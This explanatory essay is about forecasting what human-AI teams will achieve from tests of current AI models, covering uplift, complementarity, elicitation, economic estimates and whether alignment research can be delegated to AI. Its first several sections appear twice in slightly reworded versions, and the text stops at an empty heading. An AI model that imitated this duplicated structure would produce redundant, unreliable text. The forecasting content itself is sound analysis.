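# Predicting what human-AI teams will do from tests of current AI systems

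## What a forecast about human-AI teams has to predict

A human-AI team is one or more people and one or more AI systems working on the same task, regardless of who does most of the work. Forecasters try to predict what these teams will be able to do in the future, such as how often doctors with an AI assistant will reach the right diagnosis or how quickly programmers with AI agents will finish a project. Good experiments on present teams are expensive, so much of the forecasters' evidence comes from tests of current AI models working alone.

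A hypothetical law firm tests a language model by planting 100 contradictions between clauses in a set of long contracts. The firm would consider the job done if a reviewer found 90 of them. The model finds 30, and a manager concludes that lawyers working with AI will still be unable to do the job in five years.

The manager has made two inferences. The first is that because this model falls short of 90, its successors will too. The second is that because the model cannot reach 90 by itself, lawyers who use it cannot reach 90 either.

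### How either step can fail

Suppose the firm's lawyers, without any AI, find 80 of the 100 contradictions. In one possible future, the models improve a great deal and the 2031 model finds 97. The lawyers hand in its list unchanged, so the team also finds 97. The manager was right that a team does about as well as its model, but misjudged how well the 2031 model would do.

In another future, the models do not improve. The 2031 model still finds 30 contradictions, but 15 of them are among the 20 that the lawyers miss. If the lawyers can tell its real finds from its false alarms, they hand in 95. This time the manager predicted the model's performance correctly but not the team's. The team's result depends on overlap, the share of the AI's information that the human partner already has, which is half in this case. If the lawyers had already known about all 30, the team would have stayed at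 80.

Both steps also go wrong in real cases. Erdil (2025) illustrates the first in *What AI can currently do is not the story* with a table that the AI researcher Andrew Ng published in 2016 to show what AI could and could not do. The table does not mention programming, mathematics, image generation or question answering, which were the abilities people thought of first nine years later.

The second step can also make a forecast too optimistic, because people who use a model that passes a test will not necessarily do well. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026) describes work at MIT on why. Even a very capable assistant does not make a person more accurate if it repeats what the person already believes and the person does not notice. Such agreement can also do harm, because a radiologist with a wrong diagnosis may take it as independent confirmation.

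### What a test of a model alone measures

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do under stated conditions, usually without human help. A system's solo score is its result without a human partner. The law firm's model had a solo score of 30 out of 100. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that such a score is an inference about capability, not a direct measurement of it. A reader needs some theory of what makes a system good at contract review to conclude from a score of 30 that the model is poor at it. Jo and Wilson also show that reported performance can depend strongly on the evaluator's assumptions.

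The score also depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and practice that testers use to get a model's best performance. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a forecasting study in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, scored 33% on a benchmark of software repairs with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation. A forecast based only on the 33% score could have been wrong before any new model appeared, because somebody built better tools around the old one.

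The "present model" in published research is often weaker than the best one available. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) compared the language models evaluated in papers from 2022 to early 2026 with the best model publicly available at the time of testing. The median paper's models trailed by about 10 points on an index of general capability, somewhat more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later and larger Claude Opus 4.5. Among the few papers that gave their test date, the gap was 3.5 points. Yet about half of all the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. They did not rerun the tests, so nobody knows how many of the reported failures a better model would have avoided. But a forecaster who takes "AI cannot do this" from an abstract may be relying on a model that was already behind when it was tested.

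### Uplift, augmentation and complementarity

Uplift is how much better or faster people do with AI than comparable people do without it. An AI system's score when tested alone doesn't measure uplift, because that requires testing people in both conditions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an uplift study as one in which researchers compare how people perform a task with an AI system against a baseline such as internet access without AI.

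Other writers use "uplift" differently, which causes trouble when they compare results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists some of the meanings. The research organisation RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI as uplift. The UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, has tied uplift studies to harmful tasks and bad actors. OpenAI has applied the word to the change from one model version to the next, a comparison that involves no people.

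Two further terms describe how a team compares with its members. Augmentation means that the team does better than the human alone. Complementarity means that it does better than both the human alone and the AI alone. The law firm again, with invented numbers of contradictions found out of 100:

| Case | Lawyers alone | AI alone | Team | Team minus lawyers | Team minus the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
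| Weak AI that finds what lawyers miss | 80 | 30 | 95 | +15 | +15 |
| Strong AI, but lawyers strike out some of its correct finds | 80 | 97 | 90 | +10 | −7 |
| Middling AI, and lawyers stop looking where it reports nothing | 80 | 60 | 75 | −5 | −5 |

In the middle row, the lawyers make ten more finds with the AI than without it, but the firm still gets seven fewer than if it had left the list to the AI. A study that compared only lawyers with and without AI would report a success. The top row shows complementarity, and the bottom row shows neither complementarity nor augmentation.

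Real experiments produce the same patterns. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which calls complementarity "synergy", describes an experiment that kept the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy constant across several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%. The team scores differed by 21 points even though the AI's accuracy was the same. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a pooled analysis of such experiments, finds augmentation but not complementarity on average, as in the hotel review task.

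Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition for complementarity as an inequality. If L is the error that each party makes on a given set of cases, complementarity holds when

L(team) < min{L(human), L(AI)}.

They point out that the inequality guarantees little. It compares the team only with its own members, so a team that gets 12% of cases right satisfies it if its members get 10% and 9% alone. Nobody can check it without the correct answers, which arrive after the decision if they arrive at all. It also does not distinguish a gain of a tenth of a point from a gain of fifteen points, or account for whether the team needed twice the time. A forecast that teams "will achieve complementarity" therefore does not answer the law firm's question of whether lawyers with AI will find 90. The team in the middle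 row of the table finds 90 without complementarity.

### What a forecast must fix in advance

*Principles and Guidelines* provides a fill-in-the-blank sentence for describing the results of finished experiments. The blanks cover who did which task, what access to AI they had, how much the outcome changed, compared with what, and over what period. According to the paper, a claim that does not fit the sentence is probably an overreach. A forecast must specify much the same things in advance: the model, the people and how practised they are, the task, the comparison group, the date, and whether the prediction is about quality, speed or value.

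A forecaster cannot name the model a team will use years from now, but can give a rule for choosing it, such as the best model on sale to the public in the month being forecast. The rule also has to cover elicitation (the tools and prompting used with the model), because a forecast for the best model in a chat window is different from a forecast for the same model with search, code execution and a month of prompt tuning.

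The people and the time they have had to learn matter as much. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examines the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled.

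## What a forecast about human-AI teams has to predict

A human-AI team is one or more people and one or more AI systems working on the same task, regardless of who does most of the work. Forecasts about such teams predict what they will be able to do in the future, such as how often doctors with an AI assistant will reach the right diagnosis or how quickly programmers with AI agents will finish a project. Nobody can test a future team, and good experiments on present teams are expensive, so forecasters get much of their evidence from tests of current AI models working alone.

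Suppose a law firm tests a language model, an AI system that produces text and computer code from written instructions. The firm plants 100 contradictions between clauses in a set of long contracts, and considers the job done if a reviewer finds 90 of them. The model finds 30, and a manager concludes that even five years from now, lawyers working with AI won't be able to do the job.

The manager has made two inferences. The first is that future models will fall short of 90 because the present model does. The second is that lawyers who use the model cannot reach 90 because the model cannot reach it by itself.

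### How either step can fail

Suppose the firm's lawyers find 80 of the 100 contradictions without AI. In one possible future, the models improve a great deal and the 2031 model finds 97. The lawyers hand in its list unchanged. The manager was right that a team does about as well as its model, but mispredicted how many contradictions the model would find.

In another future, the models do not improve, so the 2031 model still finds 30 contradictions, but 15 of them are among the 20 that the lawyers miss. If the lawyers can tell its real finds from its false alarms, they hand in 95. This time the manager was right about the model but misjudged how the team would do. The result depends on overlap, the share of the AI's information that the human partner already has. Here the overlap is half. If the lawyers had already known all 30, the team would have stayed at 80.

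Both steps go wrong in real cases too. For the step from present to future, *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) discusses a table that the AI researcher Andrew Ng published in 2016 to show what AI could and could not do. The table did not include programming, mathematics, image generation or question answering, which by 2025 were the AI abilities people thought of first.

People also don't necessarily do well when they use a model that passes a test. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026) describes work at MIT on why. Even a very capable assistant does not improve a person's accuracy if it repeats what the person already believes and the person does not notice the repetition. It can do harm, because a radiologist with a wrong diagnosis may take the AI's agreement as confirmation.

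### What a test of a model alone measures

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do under stated conditions, usually without human help. A system's solo score is its result without a human partner, which was 30 out of 100 for the law firm's model. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that such a score is an inference about capability, not a direct measurement of it. A reader needs some theory of what makes a system good at contract review before concluding from a score of 30 that the model is poor at it.

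The score also depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and practice that testers use to get a model's best performance. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a forecasting study in which Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on a coding benchmark with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavier elicitation. A forecaster who had only the 33% score could have been wrong before any new model appeared, because somebody built better tools for the old one.

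Published studies often test language models that are already behind the best ones available. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) collected papers from 2022 to early 2026 that evaluate language models, and compared the models in them with the best one publicly available at the time of testing. The median paper's models trailed by about 10 points on an index of general capability, a third more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later, higher-tier Claude Opus 4.5. Among papers that gave their test date, the gap was smaller, at 3.5 points. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun the tests, so their audit does not show how many of the reported failures a better model would have avoided. But a forecaster who reads in an abstract that AI cannot do a task may be relying on results from a model that was already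 behind when it was tested.

### Uplift, augmentation and complementarity

Uplift is how much better or faster people do with AI than comparable people do without it. A score from testing an AI system alone doesn't measure uplift, because that requires people in both conditions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an uplift study as one that compares how people perform a task with an AI system against a baseline such as internet access without AI.

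Other writers use the word "uplift" differently, which makes results hard to compare. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists some of the meanings. The research organisation RAND uses it for any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, has associated uplift studies with harmful tasks and bad actors. OpenAI has applied the word to the change from one model version to the next, a comparison that involves no people.

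Two further terms describe how a team compares with its members. Augmentation means that the team does better than the human alone. Complementarity means that it does better than both the human alone and the AI alone. Here is the law firm again, with invented numbers of contradictions found out of 100:

| Case | Lawyers alone | AI alone | Team | Team minus lawyers | Team minus the better of the two |
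|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AI that finds what lawyers miss | 80 | 30 | 95 | +15 | +15 |
| Strong AI, but lawyers strike out some of its correct finds | 80 | 97 | 90 | +10 | −7 |
| Middling AI, and lawyers stop looking where it reports nothing | 80 | 60 | 75 | −5 | −5 |

With the strong AI, the lawyers make ten more finds than they would alone, but the firm gets seven fewer than it would if the AI were in charge of the list. In a study that compared only lawyers with and without AI, this would look like a success. The weak AI produces complementarity, and the middling one does not even produce augmentation.

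Real experiments show similar patterns. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which uses the term "synergy" for complementarity, describes an experiment that kept the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy constant across several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the team 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the team 90%. The AI's accuracy was the same in both tasks, but the team scores differed by 21 points. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a pooled analysis of such experiments, finds that teams on average show augmentation but not complementarity, as in the hotel review task.

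Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition for complementarity as an inequality. If L is the error that each party makes on a given set of cases, complementarity holds when

L(team) < min{L(human), L(AI)}.

They point out that the inequality guarantees little, because it compares the team only with its own members. A team that gets 12% of cases right satisfies it if its members get 10% and 9%. Nobody can check it without the correct answers, which decision-makers do not have when they decide. A gain of a tenth of a point satisfies it just as a gain of fifteen points does, regardless of the time and effort the gain required. A forecast that teams "will achieve complementarity" therefore does not answer the law firm's question of whether lawyers with AI will find 90, and the team with the strong AI finds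 90 without complementarity.

### What a forecast must fix in advance

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* provides a template sentence for reporting finished experiments, in which the researcher states who did which task, what access to AI they had, how much the outcome changed, compared with what, and over what period. A forecast needs to specify much the same details in advance: the model, the people and how practised they are, the task, the comparison group, the date, and whether it predicts quality, speed or value.

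If the forecast is for a date years away, the forecaster can give a rule for choosing the model, such as the best one on sale to the public that month, since no one can name the model yet. The rule also has to cover elicitation, because a forecast for the best model in a chat window will differ from one for the best model with search, code execution and a month of prompt tuning.

How much practice people have had with AI can also affect a team's results. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a reanalysis of the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, found that most of them neglected features that help participants learn, such as telling them whether they had been right. It found tentative evidence that teams did better in studies that gave this kind of feedback. Even professionals are new to the latest tools. METR (2026), a research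 organisation that tests AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers who averaged 12 years of programming but only seven months with AI coding agents. An experiment on first-time users may be little help in predicting how lawyers who have worked with AI for five years will perform.

The task has to be hard enough without AI that an assistant's help could make a measurable difference. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot study in which volunteers without AI mostly completed the laboratory protocol, so even an excellent assistant could have added little. The researchers suggest adding obstacles, such as a time limit or mislabelled samples, that are hard to diagnose without AI.

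Comparison groups without AI are getting harder to set up. Safety researchers often compare people who have AI with people who have only the internet, and Anthropic has limited the internet group to "2023 level online resources" to keep AI out. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, notes that search engines now have AI built in and that participants can use a chatbot after hours. Studies can also be biased by selection effects, which arise when the people or tasks included differ systematically from those left out. METR (2026) found more of this bias in its second study of software developers than in its first. It attributed the increase mainly to the developers' higher expectations of AI and partly to a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour. By 2031 the law firm may have no lawyers left who work without AI, so the forecast has to say whether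 "without AI" refers to the firm's lawyers in 2031, its lawyers in 2026, or people with an older model.

The gain in speed from AI differs from the gain in value because people change what they do once AI makes some tasks faster. METR (2026) gives an example in a note on task substitution. An engineer spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pull requests (proposed code changes), one hour each. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. The same work now takes six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. But the engineer keeps working eight hours and produces four documents and eight pull requests, which would have taken twelve hours before, an uplift of 50%. The gain in value is between these two figures. If value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, as METR assumes for illustration, the gain is about 41%.

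The gap between these measures widens as AI gets better at one part of the work. In METR's example, a developer starts out spending five hours on pull requests and five on other work. If AI makes the pull requests five times faster instead of twice as fast, the three figures become 67% on the old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on the new tasks. Technical workers in the survey reported a similar gap, with a median threefold gain in speed but a gain in value of only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. These are people's own estimates, and developers in an earlier METR study overestimated AI's effect on their time by an average of 40 percentage points. Quality is another separate measure, since a lawyer can finish in half the time but miss more.

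A forecast also needs a date so that people can check it. The same respondents estimated their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. The law firm's complete forecast might read, "Contract lawyers without AI find about 80 of 100 planted contradictions in a working day. In December 2031, similar lawyers with a year's practice on the best model then on sale, and whatever tools they like, will find fewer than 90."

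### Who uses such forecasts, and how they make them

AI developers use forecasts about human-AI teams to set safety thresholds. Many have published frameworks that commit them to extra precautions once their systems reach a given level of capability. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models in 2025 with added safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons. Developers often define these thresholds in terms of raising human capabilities without specifying whether people in the baseline already have access to AI.

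Governments need the same information to judge the risk of misuse, but the available studies differ on almost every item. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tabulates results on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They range from no significant uplift among 15 red-team cells in 2024 to a fourfold gain in accuracy among 57 novices in 2026. Models improved between those dates, but the participants and tasks also changed, so the two results do not establish a trend.

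Economists forecast what human-AI teams will do across a whole economy. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.7% to output over ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction, that estimate starts from the share of work that language models of the time could take on. People who plan AI-assisted research want to know how much faster their own field will move. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers from this that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming the code is as good as before.

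Forecasters use four approaches. Some start from what current models cannot do and expect future teams to run into the same limits. Others extend measured trends, such as the trend in time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a model is expected to succeed at a stated rate. A third group asks how much data, computation and feedback a machine would need to learn the task, regardless of how today's models score. A fourth group has people and AI work together now and uses the results to forecast how future teams will perform.

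## The case for reasoning from what current models cannot do

The law firm's manager reasoned from what the current model failed to do. Many careful people forecast this way, with good reason. Anyone can check a reported failure by rerunning the test, which isn't possible for an ability that no system has shown yet. Some failures also recur in one model after another, so it is reasonable to expect them in the next.

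Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, are among the best-known people who argue from what current models cannot do. In a 2025 guide to their views, they note that people disagree widely even about things they could observe now, such as how fast AI is spreading. They argue that until researchers measure the present better, effort put into prediction will be "misdirected, because we lack ways of resolving those predictions".

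Even claims about current systems can be hard to check. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), writing with three colleagues in the same newsletter, pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long by Google's own account. Google had not released the prompt, code or logs, so outsiders could not tell whether the agents had copied from the student operating systems that are easy to find online. Kapoor and his colleagues still accepted the run as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

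### A limit that two models shared

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most careful recent tests of a limit of current models. The researchers gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished, human-written papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to processors for experiments. The people who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a conference.

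The graders rejected both drafts, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including literature reviews, debugging and hundreds of experiments. They were much worse at choosing what to investigate. One agent planned to spend about 40 hours comparing three methods, but stopped exploring after five hours when the first gave some positive results. The other tried a few signals, found none that worked and concluded that no such signal existed, which its grader called a "proof by example" fallacy. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats but kept their designs. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

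Kirgis and colleagues then gave one of the questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with different software around it, and nearly all the same failures recurred, so they are unlikely to be a quirk of one model. The evidence is still only five runs on two papers, including pilot runs, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. Stronger models have come out since. MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), a research newsletter, reports that Narayanan, one of the study's researchers, is "very open" to the limits on judgement and creativity shifting quickly.

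The study also shows how easily experts misjudge what models cannot do when they rely on their impressions. Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve collaborators who work on AI research, evaluation and policy about how agents using existing models would perform. Ten of the twelve correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid. But nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

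### Limits outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to affect society slowly even if its abilities advance fast, because many of the limits are outside the AI system, and it cannot remove them by improving its own design. Their example of how slowly institutions adapt is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it.

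In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan divides the path from a new method to its social effects into four stages, each with its own limits on speed and its own kind of measurement. Benchmarks measure methods, uplift studies measure products, surveys measure early adoption, and economic indicators measure how organisations and laws adapt. A model's solo score therefore covers only the first stage. Reliability is one obstacle to turning a method into a useful product. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a proposal by Kapoor, Narayanan and their coauthors to measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind accuracy. If the law firm's model finds 90 contradictions on average but sometimes only 60, the lawyers still have to reread every contract.

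An earlier experiment by the same group gives an example of an outside limit. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues asked an agent to build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded but made two errors, one of which needed a person to step in. According to MINT, developing the app took 45 minutes and cost $25, while Apple's review took ten days. A model ten times as fast would have shortened the whole process by only about 40 minutes.

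### How Acemoglu arrives at less than 1%

Economists apply this kind of reasoning to the whole economy by asking which tasks current AI can affect. The best-known estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), which first circulated in 2024. It uses a version of Hulten's theorem to estimate the economy-wide gain, multiplying the share of tasks affected by the average cost saving on those tasks.

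Erdil sets out the inputs. About 20% of US tasks, measured by the wages paid for them, are exposed to language models, meaning that the models could automate them. Firms would find it worthwhile to automate only 23% of the exposed tasks, a figure that comes from a study of image-recognition systems. On the tasks they do automate, they save about 30% of labour costs, and labour is about half of the total cost. The calculation is then:

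- share of tasks affected: 0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046, or 4.6%
- cost saving on those tasks: 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15, or 15%
- gain for the economy: 0.046 × 0.15 = 0.0069, or about 0.7%

The 2024 draft estimated a 0.71% gain in total factor productivity, which is roughly how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) stresses that this is the total over ten years, or about 0.07% a year. Erdil calculates 0.8% instead, because if costs fall by 15%, the same money buys 17.6% more.

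The table changes the inputs to see which of them keeps the result so low.

| Assumption | Tasks exposed | Worth automating | Cost saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs, rounded | 20% | 23% | 15% | 0.7% |
| Twice as many tasks exposed | 40% | 23% | 15% | 1.4% |
| Every task exposed | 100% | 23% | 15% | 3.5% |
| Every exposed task worth automating | 20% | 100% | 15% | 3.0% |
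| AI does the labour for free | 20% | 23% | 50% | 2.3% |
| Every task exposed and worth automating | 100% | 100% | 15% | 15% |

Because the inputs multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the result. Exposure has the most room to grow, but even if AI could do every task in the economy, the gain would be only 3.5% if the other two inputs stayed the same. The estimate is low because Acemoglu assumes that all three will stay near the values measured for early systems for ten years. In practice they would probably rise together, since a better and cheaper model can do more tasks and is worth using on more of them. OpenAI cut the price of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80% in a single day in July 2026, according to MINT. Firms also pay to fit a model into their work, so the share worth automating would not rise in step with falling prices, but there is little reason to expect it to stay at 23%.

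Acemoglu then lowers the estimate to below 0.55%, because the early evidence on cost savings came from tasks that are easy to learn. Harder tasks depend more on context and often have no objective measure of success for an AI system to learn from.

Erdil accepts the original figure as reasonable for "LLMs, but better", but objects that AI in ten years will do many things that current systems cannot do at all. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* similarly objects that the paper claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the most important channels. Both objections seem right to the extent that people read the number as a forecast of what AI will do by 2034. The number is much more defensible as an estimate of what firms would gain by adopting the AI of 2024 wherever doing so was profitable. The estimate is also easy to update. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative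 AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same framework with newer studies and a wider range of occupations, and counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities.

### Model limits, method limits and setting limits

The cause of a failure determines whether the failure can help predict anything about 2031. The cause may be the particular model, the way developers train such models, or the task and its surroundings.

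A model limit is specific to one model or to the way testers ran it. Testers can identify one by repeating the test with a newer model or a better setup and seeing whether the score changes. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games that come without instructions, provided an example in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on its public games, but the official test software was discarding the model's private reasoning after every move and eventually deleting the older moves too. When OpenAI researchers kept the reasoning and condensed the older moves instead, the same model scored 38.3%, compared with their estimate of 48% for the average human tester. The 13.3% score was due in large part to the test software, so it was a poor measure of how well language models handle new problems.

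A method limit affects every model trained in a certain way. A failure is more likely to be a method limit if it recurs across companies, model sizes and generations, and if someone can explain how the training produces it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews several candidates. Language models are systematically overconfident, and one explanation is that training and testing reward a confident guess more than an admission of ignorance. A larger model trained with the same rewards would probably still be overconfident, but changing the rewards might fix the problem. Models also tend to lose old skills when developers train them on new material in sequence, which makes it hard for them to learn on the job as a person does.

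A setting limit comes from the task or its surroundings and would stop any worker, human or AI. The worker may lack some information, have no physical access, or not be allowed to take legal responsibility. We can identify a setting limit by checking whether a very good human with the same materials and permissions fails too. If 12 of the law firm's 100 contradictions involve a schedule that the client never sent, no reviewer can find more than 88. The manager's forecast that the team will find fewer than 90 will therefore still hold in 2031, unless someone obtains the schedule.

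Checking whether people can do the same task can correct a first impression of why an AI system failed. Margondai and colleagues cite a finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. The limit is in the robots, because people do the same chores in the same homes, although the physical work makes it look like a setting limit. The failures in the NeurIPS experiment are harder to classify. They recurred with a second model, which counts against a limit of one model. People had answered the same questions well enough to submit papers, which counts against a setting limit. Those people had taken months, but the agents stopped with time and money left. The remaining explanations are a method limit or a weakness that the models of mid-2026 happened to share, and comparing two models from the same period can't distinguish between them.

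Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasting events such as elections has a setting limit. They think trained teams with simple tools already get almost all they can from the available information, so more computation would not help much. An AI system that beat the best teams by a wide margin with the same information would show that they were wrong.

Only limits of the setting transfer readily to future teams. The missing schedule, for example, will also be unavailable to the model the lawyers use in 2031. Nobody has seen that model, and its developers may have trained it in a way that nobody has tried. Model limits can disappear within months, and method limits last only until someone finds a better method, and no one knows when that will be.

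Even then, a setting limit on the AI constrains the team only if the humans face it too. A lawyer can phone the client for the schedule the AI lacks, or sign an opinion that the law does not let software sign. Settings also change. In his slides, Narayanan compares AI with the electrification of factories, which required changes to organisations and business models. Factories did electrify, so the comparison is a reason to expect delay rather than a permanent limit.

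### Three earlier forecasts

Frey and Osborne's 2013 study of which jobs computers might take over shows how people can mistake a limit of a method for a limit of the task. Erdil quotes their premise that what computers can do depends on "the ability of a programmer to write a set of procedures or rules". This fit most software of the time. Then deep learning, in which a system learns from data, produced programs that do many tasks without anyone writing the rules or even understanding the internal computations.

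Part of their account has lasted, namely the expectation that computers would do best where success is quantifiable and easy to evaluate. Erdil agrees that this matters but gives a different reason, which is that a clear measure of success lets developers train a model by rewarding it for good results. Thirteen years after that account, Kirgis and colleagues make much the same distinction. They list several experiments in which agents beat expert humans at improving a fixed score, and contrast these with the open-ended questions on which their own agents failed.

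The next example is the idea of AI systems as "prediction machines", which became popular in the economics of AI after the deep learning revolution. Between 2012 and 2019, the dominant systems learned from labelled examples to predict an answer, such as what a picture showed. Economists concluded that AI would make prediction cheap and that people would start using prediction in many new places. Erdil counts this as another failed extrapolation, because later systems could write and draw. A language model is still a prediction machine in the sense that it predicts the next word, but if "prediction" includes writing a contract or a computer program, the label no longer helps a forecaster decide which tasks AI cannot do.

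Andrew Ng's 2016 table in *Harvard Business Review* described the systems of its time, so it would have misled only a reader who used it as a forecast. Sorting limits by their cause would not have helped that reader, because the table did not include programming or mathematics among the limits. The law firm runs the same risk if it tests for contradictions and never asks whether a model could negotiate the clauses.

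Erdil chose all three cases to argue against this way of forecasting, so they don't show how often it fails. People who doubted that self-driving cars would arrive early were right for a long time. Self-driving took decades, according to Narayanan's slides, which give it as an example of AI that has to learn by doing. Erdil also grants that extrapolating from current systems is often the more reliable method for tasks those systems can already do at some minimal level. Erdil objects to using it for tasks they cannot do at all, and would start there from how hard the task is.

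### Can people and AI solve alignment together?

Some AI safety researchers argue this way about alignment research, which tries to ensure that AI systems do what people intend. Leading AI developers have proposed using AI for much of this research. A pessimist can answer that present models lack originality and reliable judgement, so people working with them will not solve the hard problems. The NeurIPS experiment supports the premise about present models. So does *Guardian Angel*, though it is about writing and other personal work rather than alignment. In it, the essayist Gwern found language models ever better at coding but "powerless to augment or help me".

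The conclusion needs another premise, that the people on the team cannot supply the missing judgement. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues for something close to this in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* He compares the humans to a client who hires an expert in a field the client does not understand, and who has "no understanding of what they need, what questions to ask". An expert who ignores the client's muddled request and does what seems best may get the client's wishes wrong. Training a model on alignment research, or letting copies of it discuss the problem, would improve the expert but not the client's understanding.

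Wentworth's argument doesn't depend on any weakness of present models, so it would still apply to better ones. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* describes Wentworth's related view that AI is more likely to lead to catastrophe through "slop", meaning work that looks good but isn't, than through AI systems scheming against people.

One objection is that this argument would also imply that people can't successfully hire others for work they could not do themselves. They do so constantly, because checking work is often easier than doing it. The NeurIPS experiment partly supports this objection. AI reviewers raised many of the same criticisms as the human graders, and in fifteen rounds of revision the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. But both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the reviewer recognised quality or rejected everything. A more lenient outside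 tool did recommend accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. The human graders had also spent months on the questions they were judging, whereas nobody judging work on an unsolved alignment problem can compare it with a finished answer of their own.

How much the reply helps therefore depends on the kind of alignment work. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* is more hopeful about work that people can check by experiment or with formal methods. The essay adds that evaluators can examine both a piece of research and the process that produced it, including the AI and how people built it. It also notes that other fields have the same trouble checking AI's work, which gives companies a strong reason to solve it. This is only partly reassuring, because mistakes in those fields may do less harm and the solutions may come too late for alignment.

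Another response is to divide the work differently. Some alignment researchers propose "cyborgism", which means using language models to extend a person's own thinking instead of handing over whole projects. The NeurIPS agents handled the engineering but failed at choosing directions, so a researcher who chose the directions and left the engineering to an agent might avoid most of the failures. Kirgis and colleagues did not test such a team, but the possibility means that a model's lack of originality does not by itself determine what a team can do.

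*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, attributes slow progress in alignment research to structural barriers. It criticises the idea that this research will speed up as AI becomes more capable. Some forecasters have relied on that idea to predict that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. If the paper is right, alignment research faces a setting limit, which better models would not remove.

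The ignorance of Wentworth's client is also a limit on the human side, although clients can learn, and AI might help teach them. Researchers could test how serious the problem is as the law firm tested its model, by planting known flaws in alignment proposals and counting how many of the flaws people catch with and without AI.

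## The case for extending measured trends

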